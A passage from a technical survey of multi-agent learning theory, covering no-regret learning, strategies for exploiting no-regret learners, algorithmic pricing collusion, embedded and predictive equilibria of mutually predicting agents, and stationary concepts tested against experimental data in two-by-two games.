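The proposed remedies require some contact beforehand. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest a mediator who recommends algorithms but can't enforce them, and Ashlagi and colleagues assume an organiser who supplies them. Clifton and Riché write that agreeing on a welfare function in advance can solve the problem even if nobody yet knows the environment, but that several policies may be equally good by that measure. In the Coin Game, an L-TFT learner could mistake a cooperative partner for a defector because the partner took a different,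 equally short path to its coin. Clifton and Riché dealt with this by training the learners to keep their behaviour fairly random.

Contact beforehand is a reasonable assumption for a standards body or a group of companies writing rules together, but much less so for predicting what independent designers will do. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, object that economists study learning to find out whether play will come to resemble an equilibrium, and that assuming the learning rules start out in equilibrium "begs the question of why this should be the case".

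Fudenberg and Levine also describe settings where the choice of rule matters less. When players are matched at random from a large population and each sees only its own matches, a player is unlikely to soon meet the same opponent again, or anyone that opponent has influenced. It therefore has little to gain from teaching or punishing opponents, and a rule that maximises only its immediate payoff is close to optimal, provided the population is large relative to the player's patience.

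## No-regret learning and the choice of a learning rule

Learning equilibrium requires designers to adopt rules that are already in equilibrium with each other. Many standard learning algorithms instead guarantee that the learner will have little regret after many rounds, whatever rules the other designers choose. This guarantee restricts how the players behave on average, but it does not settle whether a designer should want such a rule.

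### Regret and average play

Suppose a player chooses actions a₁, ..., a_T while its opponent chooses b₁, ..., b_T. The player's external regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight:

maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Swap regret allows a different substitute for each action. Let f be a function that assigns a replacement to every action:

max_f Σₜ u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

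Replacing every action with the same fixed action is a special case of a swap, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. A learning rule is no-regret if its external regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponent does, and no-swap-regret if the same holds for its swap regret.

No deterministic rule can achieve this, because an opponent who foresees each action can always make it the wrong one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard randomised rules. One of them, exponential weights, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). In the shared dilemma, this bound is about 0.08 after 10,000 rounds.

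Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and privately tells each player which action it took in that round. If neither player has external regret, neither would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action instead of following this advice, and the distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If neither player has swap regret, neither would gain by departing from the advice even after hearing it, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. So the average play of two no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and that of two no-swap-regret learners approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Both sets contain every Nash equilibrium and often many other distributions. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025) trained a no-regret rule to reduce the correlation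 between players, which brought average play significantly closer to Nash equilibrium in their test games.

In the shared dilemma, both sets contain only mutual defection (DD). Whenever a player cooperated, defecting would have earned it at least 1 more, so a no-regret learner must almost stop cooperating. But this calculation holds the opponent's actions fixed. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for 1,000 rounds earns 3,000 and has an external regret of 2,000, because defecting against the same 1,000 acts of cooperation would have earned 5,000. Defecting against tit-for-tat in every round would actually have earned only 1,004. Low regret is a suitable standard for naive learners, but a learning-aware agent may do better by ignoring it.

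### A cycle without regret

Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that average play can converge even when play from round to round does not. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. Row starts with rock and Column with scissors, and they take turns switching to their best reply. Play goes through (rock, scissors), (rock, paper), (scissors, paper), (scissors, rock), (paper, rock) and (paper, scissors), then repeats.

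Over a full cycle, neither player has any swap regret. For example, when Row played paper, Column played rock and scissors equally often. Paper averaged 0 in those rounds, while rock would have averaged −2.5 and scissors −3.5. Average play is therefore a correlated equilibrium, although the players never settle on fixed actions. Both players average 0, compared with −2 in the only Nash equilibrium, where they choose at random and often tie.

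If they instead alternate between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors), they still have no external regret, because no fixed action would have averaged more than 0. But each could have turned its losses into wins by playing rock whenever it played paper. The resulting distribution of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

### Exploiting a no-regret learner

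Suppose one player, the optimizer, knows the game and knows that its opponent, the learner, uses a no-regret rule. The optimizer could keep playing one mixed action until the learner settles on a best reply. If the learner breaks ties in the optimizer's favour, the most the optimizer can earn this way is its Stackelberg value.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. They assume two players and a learner with no weakly dominated action, meaning no action that some mixture of the others always matches or beats. The optimizer slightly adjusts its mixed action so that the reply it wants is strictly best. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. The guarantee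 does not extend to several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than its Stackelberg value.

The optimizer cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is constant-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner's rule is no-swap-regret. It can sometimes earn more if the learner uses a mean-based rule, under which the learner almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Exponential weights and many other common rules are mean-based. The table shows a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the optimizer choosing the row and its payoff listed first.

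| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. It profits only from Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. Over 1,000 rounds, however, it can use the following schedule:

1. Play Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, whose total reaches 50, against 0 for Right and −500 for Middle.
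2. Switch to Bottom. Left's total falls by 1 a round, so Right overtakes it after 50 rounds.
3. Keep playing Bottom for the last 450 rounds. The learner plays Right, because Middle needs all 500 rounds of Bottom to make up its deficit, and the optimizer gets 2 each time.

The optimizer averages 0.9 per round. (A real mean-based rule switches more gradually, but this makes little difference over a long horizon.) The learner earns 0 in total and has no external regret, since no fixed action would have earned more. But its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round where it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would have switched to Middle soon after reaching Right.

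That protection can take many rounds to take effect. In one of Hartline's games, the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimizer gains 1 when the learner makes a mistake that may lower the learner's own payoff very little. If the mistake lowers it by 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.005 could let the optimizer earn 0.5 per round. Hartline also notes that low swap regret is not enough to rule out this kind of exploitation in games with private information or several stages.

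The optimizer must also know the learner's payoffs or learn them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls the optimizer's shortfall from the Stackelberg value "Stackelberg regret". *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* proves that, in one family of games, the optimizer can learn the right commitment against any no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions, but needs exponentially many rounds against a certain mean-based learner.

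### When both designers choose

If both designers choose no-swap-regret rules, they get the payoffs of some correlated equilibrium. For either designer, no switch earns more in the long run than a switch to a Stackelberg commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* compares these payoffs to show when a pair of no-swap-regret rules is an equilibrium, up to gains per round that vanish over time. It assumes that each action is either the unique best reply to some mixed action or never a best reply. Under this assumption, some pair of no-swap-regret rules is an equilibrium exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values. Every such pair is an equilibrium exactly when every correlated equilibrium gives both players those values.

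The table applies the test to four games. In the teaching game, an example from Shoham and colleagues, Row gains by teaching Column to play Right. A patient Row needs to play Up only a third of the time to do this, which gives it an average payoff of about 3.67.

| Game | Payoffs in correlated equilibrium | Stackelberg values | Are no-swap-regret rules in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes, every pair |
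| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes, every pair |
| Chicken | At most 6 in total | 4, 4 | No |
| Teaching game | 2, 1 | 3.67, 1 | No |

In Chicken, each designer would rather commit to driving straight, which teaches a learner to swerve.

The same paper proves that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, no pair of no-swap-regret rules is an equilibrium. "Almost every" means the result holds with probability 1 after small random changes to the payoffs. Matching pennies is an exception because it is zero-sum. In some games, a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent never does worse, and may do better, by replacing its own no-swap-regret rule with one that has only the weaker guarantee of low external regret.

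### Misreporting payoffs to one's own agent

Users of a platform's learning agent may be unable to change its learning rule, but they tell it their payoffs. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) treat these reports as moves in a game between the users. Each agent minimises regret for the reported payoffs, while its user cares about the true ones. Kolumbus and Nisan analyse games in which each agent's average payoff is the same whichever no-regret rules the agents use.

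In the teaching game, agents with truthful reports settle on Down and Left, which gives Row a payoff of 2. Suppose Row's user reports a payoff of 11 instead of 1 for Up against Left. The reported game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which Row's agent plays Up a third of the time and Column's agent plays Left a tenth of the time. Row's true payoff rises to about 3.47, while Column's falls from 1 to 2/3. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player with a dominant action, such as Row's Down, always has an incentive to misreport if its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium and it can choose from a wide enough range of reports. In the shared dilemma, neither user can gain by misreporting alone, because the other agent will learn to defect regardless.

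When both users misreport, both may earn less than if they had told the truth. In one example, two firms with unit costs of 1/2 choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. With truthful reports, each earns 1/36. If one firm is truthful, the other gains by reporting a cost of 3/8, because its agent then produces more and the truthful firm's agent responds by producing less. In the equilibrium between users, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. In two-by-two games of opposed interests, like matching pennies, users often have a reason to misreport too, but in equilibrium they earn the same as if both had told the truth.

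### Choosing a rule for an unknown opponent

In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) study a learner that commits to a learning rule knowing only its own payoffs. Its opponent, the optimizer, knows both players' payoffs and plays the best long-run response to that rule, breaking ties in the learner's favour. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much per round for every possible optimizer payoff function, and more for some. The paper assumes that exactly one pair of actions gives the learner its highest payoff and that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated.

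Under these assumptions, no rule dominates a no-swap-regret rule, and all no-swap-regret rules are equivalent because an optimizer can bring about the same average outcomes against any of them. But for some learner payoffs, other rules dominate the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family, which includes exponential weights.

The three-column game suggests why. Under the optimizer's schedule, the learner gets only 0, the most it can guarantee itself, and has swap regret. Suppose the learner used another rule that removed only that outcome from the available ones. An optimizer that would have chosen it would have to choose another, which cannot be worse for the learner. This argument works if the set of available outcomes has finitely many corners. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues verify this condition for a different game, in which the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three.

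Infinitely many rules are undominated, including some with high regret, so ruling out dominated rules narrows the choice only a little. In the shared dilemma, a no-swap-regret learner earns 1 against an optimizer with the usual payoffs and 5 against one that likes cooperating for its own sake. Tit-for-tat earns 3 against both. Neither rule dominates the other, and the better choice depends on how common each kind of opponent is.

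### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices between competing sellers can be high without threats of punishment or a failure to optimise, the explanations economists usually give. In the basic model, two sellers with no costs repeatedly choose prices from a fine grid between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and total demand does not depend on the price. In a single round, every Nash equilibrium has prices close to 0. Average prices also fall to this competitive level if both sellers use no-swap-regret rules or both use mean-based no-regret rules.

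Now suppose one seller draws its price from the same distribution in every round, so it cannot react or make threats. Its price is at least p with probability 1/(ep), for every p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. The other seller then earns an average of about 0.37 per round from any price in that range, because higher prices win proportionally fewer sales. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best reply, so a no-regret learner will charge almost 1 and sell in about 37% of rounds. The first seller makes the sale in the other rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round on average, so buyers pay an average of about 0.74.

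A fixed distribution like this can be in equilibrium with a no-swap-regret learning rule. The learner already best-responds to prices that don't depend on its own, and the other seller cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value against such a rule. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only that the average price stays above some small constant as the grid gets finer, but their numerical evidence supports a constant of at least 0.74.

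Hartline and co-workers propose that regulators treat a seller's behaviour as competitive if its swap regret vanishes. An auditor can estimate swap regret from market data without seeing the seller's code. In this example the learner would pass the audit, but the other seller would fail because it could have earned almost 1 per round by always slightly undercutting the learner. However, an auditor who does not know the sellers' costs can miss high prices that would be competitive at higher costs.

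### Which rules survive

Exponential weights and other mean-based rules are equilibrium choices in two-player zero-sum games and in the shared dilemma, where any two no-regret rules are best replies to each other in the long run. They are not equilibrium choices in the three-column game if the opponent only follows a schedule. An opponent who knows the rule will want to play Top and then Bottom, and the learner's designer would then prefer Left followed by Middle, which averages 0.55 instead of 0. The mean-based rule and this schedule could be in equilibrium only if the opponent also punished the learner for switching.

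No-swap-regret rules can be equilibrium choices in a wider range of games, but usually not for both players at once. In any two-player game that meets Deng and colleagues' condition, a no-swap-regret learner and an opponent that always plays close to its Stackelberg commitment are in equilibrium, up to arbitrarily small gains from deviating. The designers still have to settle whose agent commits and whose learns, and in Chicken their conflict is entirely over that choice.

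In the shared dilemma, no-regret rules are in equilibrium but earn each player only 1, while the Pareto-efficient learning equilibrium earns each player 3. Being in equilibrium is therefore a weak reason to choose no-regret rules. As long as both players cooperate, each has an external regret of 2 per round, so no rule that keeps regret low against every opponent can sustain mutual cooperation.

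## Subjective and embedded equilibria of agents that predict each other

Regret does not account for how the opponent would have responded if the player had acted differently. To predict those responses, a player needs a model of the opponent, and the opponent may also have a model of the player. Several solution concepts for this situation require each player to do as well as it can given its predictions, and require those predictions to match what actually happens.

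### Beliefs that play never contradicts

In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Lehrer call a strategy subjectively rational if it is a best reply to the player's own beliefs about its opponents' strategies. A set of such strategies, one for each player, is a subjective equilibrium if every player correctly predicts the probabilities of the play that results. Further observation can then only reinforce their beliefs, but the players can still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

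Suppose Row always defects in the repeated shared dilemma because it believes that Column will always defect. Column actually opens with defection and then copies Row's last move, and it expects Row to defect forever. Both see mutual defection (DD) in every round, as they expected. If Row switched to cooperation, it would get 0 once and 3 in every later round, for a discounted average of 3γ. This is more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection whenever γ exceeds 1/3, so the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium for players that patient. Row never discovers its mistake because it never cooperates and so never sees how Column would respond.

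Permanent DD can still result from a Nash equilibrium, one in which both players really do defect unconditionally. Kalai and Lehrer show that every subjective equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium if players know their own payoffs and see every action. Replacing the others' real responses to a deviation with the responses the deviator expects makes the deviator's beliefs true without changing play. This method fails if players are also unsure of their own payoffs, because no change in Column's strategy can correct Row's mistake about payoffs.

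### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, explained how players might arrive at such beliefs. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, updates them by Bayes's rule after every round, and plays a best reply to its current beliefs. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (In the repeated dilemma, the folk theorem means that this could be almost anything.)

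The simplest way to meet the condition is for each player to give the others' true strategies some positive probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Suppose Row gives tit-for-tat a 1% chance and gives a 99% chance to an opponent who cooperates at random half the time. Each round in which Column plays as tit-for-tat would doubles the odds on tit-for-tat. Its probability passes 50% after seven such rounds and reaches 91% after ten. The same reasoning applies if Column's strategy is a learning rule, in which case Row learns to predict how Column learns.

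The condition is hard to meet because the true strategies are themselves best replies to beliefs. Suppose both players consider three strategies equally likely: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat. A patient player's best plan is to open with defection, work out which of the three it faces, and then exploit an unconditional cooperator but return to cooperation with tit-for-tat. That plan is on neither player's list. Adding it would change the players' beliefs and therefore their best plans, which might again be missing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the list has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it.

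The omission does no visible harm in this example. Both players open with defection, each takes the other for an unconditional defector, and they defect forever. Nothing they observe contradicts these beliefs, although neither player is an unconditional defector.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty is general. In a large class of games, if each player learns to predict any strategy it considers possible, and the players consider equally rich sets of strategies, then they leave out the strategies that a rational opponent would choose. Matching pennies, where Row wins if the coins match, illustrates the argument. Let s be a non-random strategy that is a best reply to Row's beliefs. If Column considers s possible, then Row, whose set is equally rich, should consider it possible that Column always shows the opposite of what s would show. Against that opponent, Row would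 learn to predict Column's coin, and s would then match it. But the coins never match, so Column cannot have considered s possible.

*Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out a further obstacle for real agents. An agent is part of the world it tries to predict, so a true hypothesis about that world would also have to describe the agent.

### Agents that predict themselves

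Meulemans and colleagues start from this self-description. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, including the other players, and treats its own choices as coming from outside those hypotheses. Their "embedded" Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole universes, including its own behaviour. It updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations.

The agent chooses an action by predicting what it would observe given that it had taken each one. It treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. If many of the likely universes contain two copies of the same program, the agent's cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, evaluates an action only by what it causes.

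The two approaches give the same choices if the agent's beliefs about itself are statistically independent of its beliefs about others. Meulemans and colleagues argue that these beliefs often shouldn't be independent, because AI agents may be instances of one base model or may have separately arrived at similar solutions to a problem. They prove that, averaged over the agent's own prior, accounting for this dependence never makes its predictions worse. The agent also doesn't need LOLA's assumption that the opponent is naive, since it learns how the opponent updates.

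### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Defection is still the Nash equilibrium strategy. An evidential reasoner makes the same comparison as in Ille's defence of cooperation, so it cooperates if it thinks the probability that its copy will make the same choice is above 5/7.

Suppose a player believes that it faces a copy of itself with probability α, and that any other opponent would cooperate with probability m whatever the player does. Its expected payoff is 3α + 3(1 − α)m from cooperating and 1 + 4(1 − α)m from defecting. The player should therefore cooperate if α exceeds 1/3 when m is 0, or 1/2 when m is 1.

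Meulemans and colleagues show how an agent's weaker belief that it is playing a copy of itself can grow. Two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and do not know that they are identical. Because they reason alike, they always make the same choice. If they are copies, a single policy explains this record, but if they are unrelated, two separate policies must have happened to agree. Each agreement that was not already certain is therefore evidence that they are copies.

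The table applies this to the shared dilemma with α starting at 0.2. The prior over policies puts a tenth of its probability on permanent defection and nearly all the rest on policies that defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate permanently. Each extra round of defection halves a policy's probability.

| Round | Belief that the other is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
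|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 2.44 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 2.13 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.89 | 1.78 | Cooperate |
| 4 onwards | 0.69 | 3.00 | 2.24 | Cooperate |

The outcome depends on the prior, since the same agents would have defected forever if α had started below about 0.048. Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is more persuasive for two instances of one model than for agents from rival companies.

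### Subjective embedded equilibrium and embedded equilibrium

Policies and predictive models form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if each policy is an evidential best reply to its agent's model, and each model's probabilities for the whole course of play are within ε of the true ones. In the exact version, where ε is zero, an agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection probability zero, which leaves the consequences of defecting undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them by taking a limit of models in which every action has positive probability. In the twin dilemma, such a model could give mutual cooperation (CC) a probability of 1 − r and mutual defection (DD) a probability of r. However small r is, if one player defects under this model, the other does too, so CC is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

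They take this device from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action with positive probability has the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. In the shared dilemma, CC, DD and some mixtures qualify. For example, if CC and the two outcomes with a lone defector each have probability 0.1 and DD has 0.7, a player expects 1.5 whichever action it takes.

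When two players with known payoffs choose definite actions in a single round, the subjective embedded equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that pass Nigel Howard's general metarational test. This is because a player can be deterred from switching actions just by believing that the other player's sanction would accompany the switch. Neither player carries out a sanction, since both act at once.

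An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with one distribution q over possible universes, which all players know. The distribution might represent genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to have the same program play both sides. Players use each other's actual policies to predict what happens when they take their usual actions, and q to predict what would happen if they took untried ones. Every embedded equilibrium is also subjective, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded. Suppose Row expects Column to play x if Row plays its untried action a, and y if Row plays b, while Column expects Row to play b if Column plays x, and a if Column plays y. No single distribution can reproduce all four beliefs, because ax would have to be likelier than ay, ay likelier than by, by likelier than bx, and bx likelier than ax.

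Using q instead of the players' actual policies has odd consequences. Suppose q gives each player a 0.3 probability of cooperating, independently of the other. A player at CC then expects 5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 2.2 from defecting, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. CC is therefore an embedded equilibrium, even though q includes no correlation between the players' choices. If the probability is 0.8 instead, a player expects 4.2 from defecting at CC, which is more than 3, and 2.4 from cooperating at DD, which is more than 1, so the dilemma has no embedded equilibrium. The definition requires a q that fits the situation but includes little guidance on how to find one.

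The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues covers infinitely repeated games in which players see all actions and know their own payoffs. It makes three assumptions:

- Each agent always plays an exact best reply to its model.
- Each model gives every finite history a positive probability.
- Each model contains a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent itself.

Then, for every ε > 0, there is a time after which the continuing policies and models form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If all the agents start with the same model, their play also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs about themselves and others are independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

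### Reflective oracles

The third assumption raises the grain-of-truth problem again, this time for a universe that depends on the agent's own prior. Meulemans and colleagues build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among those it considers.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. One such question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, which would make any definite answer wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. In this case, it answers yes half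 the time and the program outputs 1 half the time, so there is no contradiction. A player in matching pennies avoids being predictable in much the same way.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Meulemans and colleagues use these oracles to define embedded agents whose hypotheses include universes with agents like themselves. They also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agents' own predictor, but it requires all agents to share a prior and plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

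No real agent can have such an oracle. A program can approximate some reflective oracles with answers that eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. The construction shows that mutual prediction without a regress is logically possible, but not that a practical predictor comes close to it.

### Predictive equilibrium

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, define a related equilibrium for agents that engineers can train. Each agent has a neural network that predicts the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, including the agent's own actions. After a history h, the agent plays action a with a probability proportional to

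p(a | h) · exp(β Q(h, a))

where p is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, Q is the reward it predicts will follow, and β sets how strongly reward counts. The resulting play becomes training data, so the network learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

A predictive equilibrium is a set of parameters, one for each agent, at which no agent could predict the resulting data better with different parameters. It is perfect if the predictions match the data's true probabilities. Weis and colleagues could not guarantee that an ordinary predictive equilibrium exists for neural networks. They proved that a local version exists if the set of possible parameters is closed, bounded and convex and the gradients vary continuously. At a local equilibrium, small changes in the parameters bring no first-order improvement. Another version exists if agents can randomise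 over parameters. Neither result guarantees perfect predictions.

Weis and colleagues' main theorem is that a perfect predictive equilibrium is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the predictions are perfect, p equals the agent's actual policy. The exponential factor must then be the same for every action the agent ever plays after a given history, so all of these actions have equal predicted value. The data don't cover actions the agent never plays, so they assign those actions the worst possible reward, which makes the actual policy a best reply.

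This last step shows only that some set of beliefs would justify the policy, and the trained network may not hold those beliefs. Under the formula, an action with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero, however valuable it is. If Row always cooperates, Column always defects, and both networks predict this with certainty, they are in a perfect predictive equilibrium, although Row gets 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting. A network that gave every action a positive probability and valued defection correctly could not stay in this equilibrium, because defection would become more probable in each cycle.

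### Evidence about untried actions

Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn their payoffs, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. They prove the same for subjective Nash equilibrium. An agent may be convinced that any change of policy would be disastrous, and it never learns otherwise because it never makes the change. Subjective equilibrium therefore predicts very little in this setting unless something else restricts the beliefs.

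The dispute over evidential reasoning is also about an untried action. According to causal decision theory, the twin's choice does not depend on the player's current action, so defecting against a cooperating twin would earn 5. An evidential reasoner replies that a player who defects should expect its twin to have defected too. As long as both cooperate, the record of play cannot settle the dispute. Spohn defends dependency equilibria as rational, not just descriptive of how people behave, by allowing for causal links between the players' decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent can cooperate in the same way without evidential reasoning if it falsely believes that the environment copies its action.

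Exploration would supply the missing evidence, and Meulemans and colleagues recommend it as a remedy for false beliefs, but it can also destroy cooperation between twins. Suppose each twin cooperates except for accidental defections in 1% of rounds, independently of the other. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, both learn that when one defects, the other nearly always cooperates. A player who cares only about the current round will then expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 from defecting and 2.97 from cooperating, so cooperation cannot last. It could last if the twins explored in the same rounds, for instance by sharing random numbers. It could also last if they treated accidental defections as no evidence about deliberate ones, but then exploration would no longer test the belief that keeps them cooperating.

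## Impulse balance, payoff sampling and other stationary concepts

The agents in a subjective equilibrium predict each other and choose the best reply to their predictions. Other solution concepts assume that players follow a much simpler rule of thumb, such as trying each action a few times and keeping the one that earned more. They then look for choice frequencies that the rule, once players reach them, continues to produce. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, call these stationary concepts and count Nash equilibrium among them. The frequencies describe average play after a long time, and players need not be choosing best replies.

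### Five predictions for one game

The concepts are easiest to compare on a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. This one, from Selten and Chmura's experiment, is an asymmetric version of matching pennies.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. In the Nash equilibrium, each player's mix makes the other indifferent between their two actions. Row is indifferent when q = 10(1 − q), so q is 10/11. Column is indifferent when 1 − p = 10p, so p is 1/11. Each player's probabilities therefore depend only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff from Up against Left rose from 10 to 20, the equilibrium probability of Up would stay at 1/11. In experiments, however, people tend to choose an action more often when it pays more.

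Impulse balance equilibrium, which Selten proposed, comes from a theory of how people correct their mistakes. An archer who misses to the right aims further left next time. Similarly, a player who sees that the other action would have paid more has an impulse towards it, equal to the payoff it missed. Let a and b be Row's impulses towards Up and Down, and c and d Column's impulses towards Right and Left. In equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions cancel:

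p(1 − q)b = (1 − p)qa

pqc = (1 − p)(1 − q)d

Solving these gives odds of √(ad/bc) for Up against Down and √(bd/ac) for Left against Right.

Selten and Chmura measure losses from the player's guaranteed payoff, which is 9 for Row and 8 for Column, and count them double by halving the part of every payoff above that level. Row's 10 becomes 9.5, while Column's 18 and 9 become 13 and 8.5. This makes a = 0.5, b = 9.5, c = 5 and d = 0.5, so p is about 0.068 and q about 0.580. If Row's payoff from Up against Left rose to 20, p would rise to about 0.19.

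Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, adds noise to the best reply. Players choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its expected payoff. In this game the conditions are

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(11q − 10)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(1 − 11p)))

At λ = 0 both players choose at random, and as λ grows the solution approaches the Nash equilibrium. The prediction depends heavily on λ: the predicted probability of Left is 0.63 at λ = 1 and 0.76 at λ = 2.

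In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls a random sample of the other player's past choices and plays the best reply to it. With samples of 12, Row plays Up only if at least 11 of the choices it recalls were Left. The probability of Up is therefore p = q¹² + 12q¹¹(1 − q), where q is the probability that Column plays Left. Column plays Left only if at least 11 of the 12 choices it recalls were Down, so q = (1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹.

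In payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1998, a player tries each action the same number of times and picks the one with the higher total payoff, without reasoning about the opponent. With six trials of each action, Down earns Row at least 54 in total. Up earns 10 per trial against Left and nothing against Right, so Row can pick Up only if all six trials of Up are against Left, and p is almost exactly q⁶. Column picks Left only if none of its trials of Right is against Up, so q is almost exactly (1 − p)⁶.

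The table compares the predictions with what people did over 200 rounds.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 0.043 | 0.628 |
| Action sampling, 12 choices | 0.090 | 0.705 |
| Payoff sampling, 6 trials | 0.071 | 0.643 |
| Impulse balance | 0.068 | 0.580 |
| Observed | 0.079 | 0.690 |

Once λ or the sample size is fixed, each concept gives exactly one prediction in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. Under payoff sampling, players need only a record of their own payoffs, while action sampling and impulse balance require them to know their own payoff table and see what the opponent did.

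### Payoff sampling in the shared dilemma

In the shared dilemma, defection is the best reply to any sample of past choices, so action sampling predicts mutual defection. Impulse balance, in the general form that Selten and Chmura sketch, also predicts mutual defection, because a cooperator always has an impulse to defect and a defector never has one to cooperate. Payoff sampling can give a different prediction.

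In a large population, a share p of the players cooperate. Occasionally a player tests each action k times, each time against a new random opponent, and adopts the action with the higher total payoff. If cooperation wins this test with probability w(p), then p changes at the rate w(p) − p.

With one trial each, cooperation earns 3 or 0 and defection earns 5 or 1. Cooperation does better only if it is tried against a cooperator and defection is tried against a defector, which happens with probability w(p) = p(1 − p). The rate of change is w(p) − p = −p², which is negative for every positive p. Cooperation dies out, and universal defection is the only rest point.

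With two trials each, the totals depend on how many cooperators each action meets:

| Cooperators met | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |

Cooperation wins if it meets at least one cooperator while defection meets none. It ties if it meets two while defection meets one. Splitting ties evenly gives

w(p) = (1 − p)²[1 − (1 − p)²] + p³(1 − p)

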